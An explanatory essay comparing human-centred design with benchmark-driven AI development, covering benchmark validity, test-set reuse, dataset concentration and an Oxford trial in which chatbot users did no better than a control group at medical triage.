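# Human-centred design and benchmark-driven development of AI: should understanding users come before optimising performance?

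## What are human-centred design and benchmark-driven development?

Human-centred design and benchmark-driven development are two ways of deciding what a computer system should do and whether a new version improves on the old one. In human-centred design, designers study the people who will use a system, their tasks and their surroundings, build the system based on what they learn, and repeatedly test it with those people. In benchmark-driven development, researchers choose what to work on and judge progress mainly by scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare AI models on equal terms. Much AI research is benchmark-driven. Human-centred design developed separately, among psychologists and engineers who wanted to know why people struggled with computers, and some of its practitioners now argue that AI developers should adopt it.

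### A skin-lesion classifier and its score

Suppose a team wants software that classifies photographs of moles as either "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, or "harmless", and collects 10,000 photographs, each with a biopsy result that gives the correct answer. The team uses 8,000 of them as training data. The program predicts an answer, compares it with the biopsy result, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. The team keeps the other 2,000 out of training and uses them as test data, because a program can memorise photographs it has seen, and a high score on those wouldn't show how well it classifies new ones.

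If the team publishes the 2,000 test photographs with a scoring rule, such as the share of correct answers, it has created a benchmark. Other groups can then run their own models on the same photographs. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by such scores or, for some chatbots, by users' votes. A group that wants to climb it tries a larger model or a different training method and keeps whatever raises the score. This routine is quick and cheap, and it drove much of the progress that made AI useful.

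But somebody has to choose the scoring rule, and the choice matters. Say 200 of the test photographs show melanomas, and two models do as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 2,000 | 1,840 (92%) | 1,880 (94%) |
| Melanomas missed, out of 200 | 30 | 50 |
| False alarms, out of 1,800 harmless moles | 130 | 70 |

Model B tops the leaderboard, but it misses 20 more cancers than Model A and raises 60 fewer false alarms. If a missed melanoma is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 30*c* + 130 for Model A and 50*c* + 70 for Model B, so Model B is better only when *c* is below 3. Counting right answers treats the two errors as equally bad, which sets *c* at 1. The proper value depends on what happens to a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed and on how many needless referrals a clinic can handle, so nobody can determine it from the photographs.

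The 94% is also a model-alone score, meaning that no doctor or patient took part in the test. The result with users is how many melanomas doctors catch when they use the program, and it could be higher or lower.

### The same classifier under ISO 9241-210

The usual reference for human-centred design is the standard ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviewed and confirmed in 2025. It sets out four activities: understand and specify the context of use, specify the user requirements, produce design solutions, and evaluate them.

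The standard defines the context of use as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". The classifier team has to go and find out whether the user is a general practitioner deciding whether to refer a patient, a dermatologist with a magnifying scope and twenty years' practice, or a worried person at home with a phone. It also has to learn who takes the photograph and in what light. The standard's definition of a user includes people who operate a system, work from its output or maintain it. The standard also covers stakeholders, such as the patient, who may never operate the software. The team profiles the user groups and describes how surgeries currently deal with suspicious moles. It might discover that doctors already refer nearly every doubtful mole and that patients' delays come from the wait for a biopsy, in which case a more accurate classifier in the surgery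 might change very little.

Next the team turns needs into testable requirements. For example, the program might have to answer within the length of an appointment and reject a blurred photograph instead of guessing. The team also sets the value of *c* at this stage. If doctors and patients judge a missed melanoma to be as bad as twenty needless referrals, the team should build on Model A, even though it lost on the leaderboard.

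Designs come third, and the standard accepts early prototypes as crude as a sketch or a static mock-up. Before training a model, the team could show doctors printed screens with made-up answers and see whether "melanoma, 31%" leads to a referral. They could also test whether a plain "refer" works better or makes doctors stop looking at the mole themselves.

In the evaluation, accuracy describes the users' results rather than the program's. ISO measures usability by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and defines effectiveness as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. The team would therefore count the melanomas that doctors refer with the program's help, along with the time and money they spend, and would keep monitoring after installation. The standard also separates verification, which is evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, from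 validation, which is evidence that it does its intended job in the place where people will use it. A high score on the test photographs could serve as verification but not as validation, because it doesn't show how the program performs where doctors will use it.

Human-centred design is iterative. According to the standard, designers cannot fully specify an interaction at the start because many needs emerge only when people have something to react to. Each evaluation therefore feeds back into the requirements, and the four activities apply at any stage of development. ISO describes its approach as complementary to existing methods, so a team could also use benchmarks. The practical difference would lie in which one decides when they disagree. The standard gives no figures to support its claims that poor understanding of user needs is a major source of system failure and that human-centred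 design brings "substantial economic and social benefits".

### From IBM to AI

Most of this cycle had been published by the mid-1980s. In *Designing for Usability*, Gould and Lewis (1985) set out three principles from work at IBM: an early focus on users and their tasks, measurement of people actually using the system, and iterative design, in which designers repeatedly test and modify the system. They also surveyed people attending IBM's talks and classes on human factors, and found that the principles were far from obvious to them.

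Some of the designers who neglected their users were already building AI. In *How to Design Usable Systems*, Gould (1995) suggested that designers in research settings, where goals are often mixed, were the most reluctant to specify who their users were. A group might want to advance speech recognition as a discipline or to build a typewriter that takes dictation. Gould knew of one group that was building an expert system, a kind of AI prominent at the time, to help computer operators, but had no plans to interview the operators or watch them work.

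In participatory design, which Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed from the 1970s, workers take part in design decisions as well as being consulted. Gould's chapter mentions a version in which some workers join the design team, and recommends it where morale is so low that staff might otherwise reject the system. The Scandinavians' aim, by contrast, was to give workers a say over their own jobs.

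The principles of Gould and Lewis have had more influence than their evidence warrants. Cockton (2008), in *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles*, re-examined the original papers and concluded that the principles were generalisations after the fact. Work on the main example, a voicemail system, began before its designers had formulated the principles, so it could hardly show what happens when they are applied from the start. Cockton found few if any convincing examples of success through early user study or measurement, and thought good basic design practice deserved more of the credit. He also doubted that user researchers could ever go first, because technologists almost always do.

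Human-centred design arose because engineers in the personal-computer boom of the 1980s designed mainly for experts. Xu, who brought the approach to AI, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) that AI is at the same point, and that the consequences will be far worse if developers repeat the neglect. Xu (2019), in *Toward human-centered AI*, had already asked developers to consider nontechnical factors as well as the technology. Xu's framework from that year, restated in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), calls for a balance of three parts: technology that combines human and machine intelligence, human factors such as control and explanation, and ethics, including fairness and privacy. A classifier that beat every rival on the test photographs but failed on dark skin would fall short on ethics.

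Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that more automation need not mean less human control. Engineers had long placed systems on a ten-level scale from 1978, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman replaces this scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control. An airbag has high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Piano playing is the opposite, since its purpose is for the player to exercise mastery. For complex, poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants both to be high. A doctor who can set how readily a classifier raises an alarm, inspect its reasons and overrule it would have something like that combination.

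The two frameworks differ on whether an AI system can be a collaborator. Xu allows that it may be one, as well as a tool, provided people keep the final authority. Shneiderman rejects any description of computers as teammates. Neither author opposes benchmarks. Shneiderman lists benchmark tests among the practices that make systems reliable, and Xu presents human-centred AI as a complement to technology-centred work. Both rely heavily on accidents as evidence; Shneiderman, for example, cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Accidents are good evidence that particular designs failed, but they can't be used to estimate how often the recommended approach would have prevented the failure.

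### Guest's objection

"Human-centred AI" has become a popular label. In *We're only human after all*, a critique of the idea, Ryan (2025) counted more than 1,600 academic texts that use the label and 27 universities with laboratories devoted to it. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest considers the phrase redundant. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2026), she treats AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to perform some human cognitive labour. By that definition, an abacus can be AI, and so can an alarm clock, which replaced the people who once woke others by tapping on their windows. All AI must then be centred on humans, because it all involves human thinking somewhere, and what matters is how the relationship affects the person.

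Guest sorts these relationships into enhancement, which is beneficial, replacement, which is neutral, and displacement, which is harmful. One device can fall into more than one category. A calculator does an adult little or no harm, but it displaces the skill of a child who has not yet learned to add. The same test works well on the classifier. An experienced dermatologist might benefit from it as a second look, while a trainee who relies on it might never learn to assess a mole. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, however, Guest rates language models, image generators and chatbots as displacement in every case considered, which seems inconsistent with the more careful treatment of the calculator.

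In the preprint, Guest also urges the field to "reject benchmarks as meaningful". Guest argues that a match between a machine's output and a person's is only a correlation, and that no number of correlations can establish that the machine thinks as a person does. This is a strong objection to treating a score as evidence of human-like intelligence. It is much weaker against the mole benchmark, which compares answers with biopsies and requires no theory of how the machine thinks.

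### Three claims that people run together

Critics of benchmark-driven AI tend to make three claims together: AI research neglects users, benchmark scores do not show that users benefit, and understanding users should come before optimising performance. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Whether researchers neglect users depends on what they do day to day. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* reports Shneiderman's complaint that much of computer science is done with little regard for the human user, and Xu writes that human-centred work often begins after a project's critical technical decisions. Both have a stake in the claim, though they know the field. Even if they are right, researchers could ignore doctors completely and still help them if every extra point on the mole benchmark reliably led to fewer missed cancers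 in their surgeries.

Whether benchmark scores show benefit to users is a question about measurement, separate from whether developers should study users before optimising. At a conference covered in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022), Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research argued that developers ask what models can do when they should ask what people can do with them. Her example was a Palestinian man who posted "Good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, which the site's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". He was arrested, and the company later apologised. That error would barely change an average score over thousands of sentences. A team could accept all this and still optimise first, as long as it ran a proper trial with users before release. Scores could also mislead in a field with plenty of conscientious user research.

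The claim that understanding users should come first is the hardest to establish, and it does not follow from the other two. Cockton's observation that technologists innovate first counts against it as a general rule. So does the concession in Gould's own chapter that designers cannot expect users to invent radically new ideas, although users can comment usefully once they see one. But the claim could hold even if benchmarks measured benefit perfectly. A team might build an excellent mole classifier, prove in a trial that it helps doctors, and only then learn that patients in that district were dying because they could not get an appointment.

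## Why is AI research organised around benchmarks, and what do they leave out?

Benchmarks took hold in AI because DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of the work, wanted to know what its money was buying. Early researchers had promised a great deal. As background to DARPA's adoption of benchmarks, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading figures in the field, gave a group of students one summer in 1966 to build a significant part of a visual system. After years of disappointment, DARPA's staff couldn't tell whether anybody had made progress on such problems, so in the late 1980s the agency began to insist on narrow, concrete tasks, such as turning recorded speech into text. Everyone got the same data for building a system, and the organisers scored each system on data its builders had not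 seen.

Researchers call this the common task framework, or the shared-task method. The mole benchmark is a small example. Accounts of the method's early effect differ. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that DARPA's first speech benchmark in 1987 showed AI systems doing no better than "dumb" statistical methods, which helped bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in interest and funding. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) says the winter came first and describes benchmarks as the funders' response to it.

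The method's best-known success is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with an annual contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries by a wide margin, and companies then invested heavily in the technique. Biologists have run a similar contest, CASP, since 1994, in which entrants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. One program eventually outperformed all earlier methods, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

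### Donoho's case for shared scores

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) credits recent progress in AI to sharing data, sharing code, and competing on tasks with a fixed scoring rule, whereas most people credit neural networks. Where all three practices are normal, a researcher can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and see whether the score goes up. The score reduces a paper's contribution to one number that anybody can reproduce, so nobody has to take the result on trust.

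Donoho tests the idea by looking at cases where one habit is missing. Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like, but the competing teams generally didn't share their code, so others couldn't build on their work. Researchers who share data and code without a defined task have nothing to compete over. Clinical researchers can seldom share patients' records, so outsiders can't run code on them. Donoho also suspects that other designs could have produced the same jump in accuracy as the 2012 winner, and that if one of them had entered that year, it might have attracted the money and followers instead.

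The argument rests on Donoho's decades of experience and on the observation that fields with all three habits have moved fast. It isn't a controlled comparison, and the fields that took up the habits may have been the ones where success was already easy to score. The clinical example also gives reason to doubt that benchmarks will do for patients what they did for image recognition, since medical data are among the hardest to share, even though medicine has some of the clearest needs.

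### What a held-out test set guarantees

A test that is easy to run is useful only if a good score predicts good results on new data, and there is a mathematical reason to expect that it will.

Take one model that its makers finished before anyone looked at the test. It has a true error rate, which is the share of mistakes it would make on an endless supply of similar items. The test estimates that rate from *n* items. Each item is like one toss of a biased coin, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of *n* tosses strays far from the coin's real bias:

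P(measured error is more than ε away from true error) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Now suppose that *k* models take the same test. Any of them might get a lucky or unlucky set of items. The chance that at least one does is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, which is 2*k*e^(−2nε²). Lecture notes from Georgia Tech use this step, known as the union bound, to extend the guarantee from one classifier to many. Setting the sum equal to δ, the risk of error that one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives:

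ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the *k* measured errors lies within ε of the true one.

For a test of 10,000 items, 1,000 models and a 5% risk, 2*k*/δ is 40,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. A single model would have had a margin of 1.4 points, and a million models would have one of only 3.0, because the number of models enters through a logarithm. This is why one test set can serve a whole field. The number of items matters much more, since halving the margin takes four times as many. With 2,000 photographs, the two mole classifiers each have a margin of 3.3 points, which is wider than the 2-point gap between them. (The formula is cautious, and a test that compared their answers photograph by photograph might well separate them.)

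The guarantee holds only if the test items are independent draws from the same source as the future items and the models do not depend on the test. Researchers routinely break the second condition by looking at the scores, adjusting their models and trying again on the same items.

In principle, this can make test scores badly misleading. Somebody could submit a thousand sets of random guesses to a yes-or-no test, keep the ones that scored above half, and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers would score well on that test despite being built entirely from guesses. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in the worst case, when each model can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of models and *n* the number of test items. For 1,000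 models and 10,000 items that is about 0.32, so the margin could go from 2.3 points to tens of points. They also show that the danger shrinks as the number of possible answers rises, and they note little concrete evidence of serious damage in the popular benchmarks with many categories.

Moritz Hardt, one of the three, has since published a book about this puzzle (2026). In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt writes that statisticians said to lock the test set in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet. Hardt therefore calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The essay opens with the usual complaints about benchmarks, including narrow goals, gaming, bias and an advantage for big companies. Hardt concedes that "All of this is true", but is interested in why the practice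 worked anyway.

### The ImageNet re-test

The best evidence that benchmarking worked comes from a study designed to test whether it had failed. By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning models to the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. They then ran more than sixty existing models on the new images.

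Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one went from 82.9% to 72.2%. By one measure, the drop cancelled about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely moved. The original leader came third on the new images, and AlexNet, the 2012 winner, was 64th on both lists. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

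A model that was 10 points better on the old images was therefore about 11 points better on the new ones.

Chance could not explain the fall, because it shifts a score on 10,000 images by about 1 point either way. Over-tuning to the old images would have made the later models fall furthest, since they came out of more years of tuning, but they fell slightly less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were a little harder than the originals, even though they had tried to match them. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models' scores almost exactly matched the old ones.

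An accuracy of 83% thus depended heavily on how somebody had cleaned the data, but the ranking of the models held up. Rankings on ImageNet also carry over to many other image datasets. Researchers built one called ImageNot from noisy web data, designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they retrained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Hardt concludes that, in general, benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but their scores don't carry over to other datasets.

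That helps anyone choosing between training methods, but it helps the clinic less. Repeating a test can show that a score was lucky, but it can't fix a scoring rule that doesn't match what users care about. A new batch of mole photographs would probably put Model B ahead of Model A again, even though Model B misses more melanomas.

Hardt doubts that benchmarks are as reliable for language models, the systems behind chatbots, as they were for earlier models. Language models are trained on huge collections of web text, and outsiders, and sometimes even the developers, don't know how much of a test was in that text. A weaker model may score higher than a better one because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing, so that all are equally prepared.

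Language models also do many tasks, and a leaderboard has to combine the results. Suppose it adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total leads. Model X beats Model Y on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so X leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points to Y's 5. Then two weak models are added. They rank below both X and Y on the first two tasks but between Y and X on the third, where X drops to fourth. X now has 6 points and Y still has 5, so Y leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks of this kind. He also notes that once models outperform the people who grade them, researchers run out of ways to mark the answers, and models used as judges favour their own output.

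### Do researchers neglect users?

The case for benchmarks so far is strong, but it concerns methods. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct study of whether researchers neglect users. It examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions line by line, more than 3,500 sentences in total, and noted every quality presented as desirable. They also recorded whether each paper tied its project to a social need.

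Performance came first, in 96% of the papers. Generalisation, building on past work, quantitative evidence, efficiency and novelty followed, all above 75%. On the question of need, the results were:

| How the paper treats a need in society | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Does not mention one | 68% |
| States one without justifying the connection | 17% |
| Gives some justification | 11% |
| Justifies the connection rigorously | 4% |

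Only two papers mentioned that their work might do harm. Birhane and colleagues also noticed that the papers measured performance by averaging over individual predictions, weighting each one equally, and never discussed that choice. The same equal weighting put Model B at the top of the mole leaderboard.

These numbers have limits. NeurIPS and ICML exist largely to publish methods, so a sample of their papers will contain few hospital trials. The most cited papers are also likely to be the most general, and a better training algorithm may help thousands of users whom its inventors never thought about. The sample stops in 2019, before chatbots reached the public. When two reviewers independently marked the same paper's values, their agreement was moderate.

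Birhane and colleagues chose conference papers partly because space is limited and authors have to decide what to emphasise. Those choices are a fair guide to what authors expected reviewers to reward. They show that a researcher could reach the top of the field without explaining who needed the work, but not that the researcher knew nothing about users or that users were worse off.

Koch and colleagues used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers, to see which datasets researchers worked with from 2015 to 2020. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition or image generation. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when papers use all the available datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one.

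By 2020 the median concentration of dataset use across tasks was 0.60. A task with five datasets would reach that figure if researchers had used them 54, 26, 10, 6 and 4 times. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.11 over the period, though it rose less in language research. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses.

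Concentration alone is weak evidence of neglect. Researchers need shared data to compare their models, and large datasets are expensive to make, so some concentration would occur even if the shared-task method were working well. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to judge many of the trends. The origins of the datasets are stronger evidence. In half of the computer-vision tasks, at least 71.9% of the papers' dataset use involved data created for a different task. In image generation, only about 7% of papers evaluated their models on data made for image generation. Language research was again the exception, with a median of 27.4%. Researchers were also creating datasets for their own tasks, but using them less.

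Borrowing a dataset may be harmless when researchers only need a convenient way to test a method, but it becomes a problem if somebody treats the result as evidence about a particular use. Koch and colleagues give the example of face recognition, which police forces use. Research in that field relied on a small number of datasets. Several contained serious racial and gender biases, and the makers of two have since withdrawn them. A researcher who interviewed the people affected might have questioned those datasets earlier, but competing on benchmarks gave nobody a reason to conduct such interviews.

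### What a score is evidence of

Makers of language-model benchmarks usually want to measure something broader than success on their own questions, such as "reasoning" or "safety". Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence tests, and say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers deal with this problem. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six major conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark, by searching titles and abstracts and then screening the results, first with a language model and then by hand. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

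About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% gave margins of error or ran a statistical test when comparing models. If a benchmark has 500 questions and ranks ten models, the formula for held-out tests guarantees each score only to within 7.7 points, so a lead of two or three points may well be noise.

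Mathematics tests show how a benchmark can lack validity. Suppose a benchmark reuses questions from an exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still fail on the harder arithmetic in an engineer's spreadsheet. Bean and colleagues make a similar point about GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but treating a high score as proof of logical reasoning is a much bigger step. Models have done noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data.

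The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential ones. A single expert judged most of the papers, and a check on 46 papers found only moderate agreement between two readers. The review also counts what authors reported, so a benchmark may be valid even if nobody argued that it was, though users can't rely on its validity until someone has checked it.

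Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) think the problem can't be fixed for some benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* compares "general" benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book. The museum claims to hold everything in the world, but Grover finds rooms with odd, incomplete categories, and the rest is "included" only through a door to the outside, as *AI off the Rails*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, explains.

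They argue, roughly, that any benchmark is a finite set of items that somebody collected at a particular time for particular reasons. To count as a sample of a general ability, the items would have to be drawn from a description of everything the ability involves. Nobody has such a description for "understanding language" or "seeing", so benchmark makers use the tasks that are available and give them a broad name. A high score then supports claims about those tasks and little else. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark can represent a task only if someone has specified that task well, and that SuperGLUE, a popular collection of language tests with "general" in its full name, does not meet this condition.

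Narrow tests can sometimes predict performance on other tasks. Models that were better at telling dog breeds apart on ImageNet, for example, were usually better on other image datasets too. But those datasets were also benchmarks, with tidy images and known answers, so the results don't establish that a score predicts how much a person gains from using the model. Finding that out takes a trial with users.

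### Costs that don't appear on the leaderboard

Even a perfectly valid measure of accuracy would leave out the money, time and hardware needed to run a model. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) borrow an idea from economics and treat the leaderboard and the person who uses a model as two consumers who get different benefits from the same product. The leaderboard's benefit depends on accuracy alone. The user's also depends on the price of computing and electricity, the wait for an answer, and the need for a machine large enough to run the model. An extremely inefficient model is therefore worth less to the user but keeps its place on the leaderboard.

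Suppose a third mole classifier gets 95% of the photographs right but takes four minutes to answer. It would rank above both of the others on a leaderboard that counts right answers, but be close to useless in a ten-minute appointment. A model that matched Model B's 94% while running on an ordinary phone might be the most valuable of all to a rural clinic, but that advantage wouldn't raise its score.

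Researchers seem to have cared about efficiency, though mostly for reasons of their own. Of the papers Birhane and colleagues read, 84% presented efficiency as a virtue, but only 15% of those valued needing few resources. More often, they valued efficiency as a way to train a bigger model on more data. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky would keep leaderboards but have them publish each model's size, energy use and response time, so that users can weigh these for themselves. This reform is sensible and easy to make, but it covers only what a machine can record, which leaves out the time a doctor spends checking a doubtful answer.

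### Ranking methods and certifying usefulness

Defenders of benchmarks can accept nearly all of this. They reply that benchmarks were never meant to certify that a system is useful, and that a test can still be good at ranking methods without doing so.

Freiesleben and Zezulka make the reply more precise by asking what someone wants to conclude from a score and which further assumptions that conclusion depends on. An engineer who uses ImageNet to see whether image classification is improving needs the test to represent that task reasonably well and to agree with other tests of it. If officials use WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts, to choose a forecasting system, the scores have to reflect the consequences of the decisions that people will make with the forecasts. A system with a slightly better average could be the worse choice if its errors fell on the days when a city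 had to decide whether to evacuate.

ImageNet was useful for comparing techniques even though it had no users, so method papers alone can't show that the field neglects users. But benchmarks are also used to judge products. Koch and colleagues observe that companies increasingly use them to decide whether an algorithm is ready for live use, and Hardt notes that chief executives quote their score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. The two uses are easiest to keep separate when a researcher publishes a technique and somebody else builds a product with it, since the second team can study its own users. With a chatbot, the model on the leaderboard is often the product itself, and there may be no second team to do that.

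Benchmarks also take far less work than trials with users. A researcher can rerun a benchmark in minutes, and so can any sceptic. A trial in a doctor's surgery needs doctors, patients, permission and months of work, and nobody can repeat it just by running code. The ease of checking that Donoho admires therefore favours benchmark work over trials, even among researchers who believe that both matter.

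## Do people do better when the model scores better?

A few research groups have run the slower kind of test, in which people use the model and researchers assess what they do. One of the most informative is the Oxford trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a chatbot helps ordinary people decide what to do about a health problem. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, worked on the trial with doctors and computer scientists.

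### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each. The possible answers ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache, which could mean bleeding around the brain. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and the researchers combined these lists into a marking scheme.

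The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults living in the UK to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Their answer about conditions counted as right if it included at least one on the doctors' list.

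The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no participant involved. This allowed them to see where right answers disappeared:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

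For a patient, choosing the right care matters more than naming the disease, but the models were much worse at it, even when they worked alone. GPT-4o's answer matched the doctors' choice in 64.7% of cases, Command R+'s in 55.5% and Llama 3's in 48.8%. Participants who used the models chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the control group did about equally well. GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 therefore gave its users no detectable advantage.

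The chatbots made no measurable difference to the choice of care, but their users were worse at identifying the cause. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users'. For example, if a third of chatbot users had named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

### Where the right answers went

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the student's headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, including the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one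 mentioned that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A doctor would probably have asked. Bean pointed out to NPR that doctors learn to ask about symptoms patients might not realise they should mention (Riddle, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). The models also made mistakes of their own. One reply focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case, and in one conversation a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

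Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant often failed to pick it out. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of those were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident", but a chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 psychiatric emergencies as less urgent than they were, and reported high confidence every time.

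Some simple arithmetic shows how much this second problem limits the value of a better model. Let *m* be the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition, *a* the share of users who then name one, and *b* the share who name one when the model hasn't. The share of users who end up right is

r = ma + (1 − m)b

For GPT-4o, *m* was 0.657 and *r* was below 0.345. Even if *b* were zero, *a* could be no higher than 0.345/0.657, or about 0.53. If a model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, *m* would be 1 and *r* would equal *a*, so at most 53% of users would name a relevant condition, unless they also got better at recognising good suggestions. A model that offered fewer wrong alternatives might help them do that, but it wouldn't score higher on a test that only checks whether the right answer appears somewhere.

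### Exam questions and simulated users

Developers usually test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared the models' scores with the participants' results. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, models scored above 80% while the participants using them scored below 20%. Some of these comparisons rest on very few questions (only six on tinnitus), which could hide a weak relationship but is less likely to explain such large gaps.

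Simulated users, meaning AI models that play the part of people, did much better than real people in this study and were far too uniform, although they seem an inexpensive way to get closer to real use. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

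The simulation only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard when choosing care. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, GPT-4o's human users scored about 3 points higher, and the other two models' users 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated. A likely reason is that the simulated patient worked from the doctors' text and described symptoms much as another model would predict, whereas real people forget things, ask leading questions and get distracted.

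### What the trial leaves open

The participants were paid volunteers reading about invented cases, without the fear that might make a real patient describe a headache more or less carefully. The scenarios covered common conditions, and a chatbot may be more useful for a rare disease that a search engine wouldn't find. The marking may also exaggerate the first gap, because participants listed few conditions, and an answer that lists many is more likely to include a right one.

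The models date from 2024. OpenAI told NPR that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since dealt with some of the concerns. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users will benefit. The trial tested only three models, so it is much better evidence that there is a gap between model-alone scores and results with users than of how that gap changes as models improve.

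### How models lose track of a conversation

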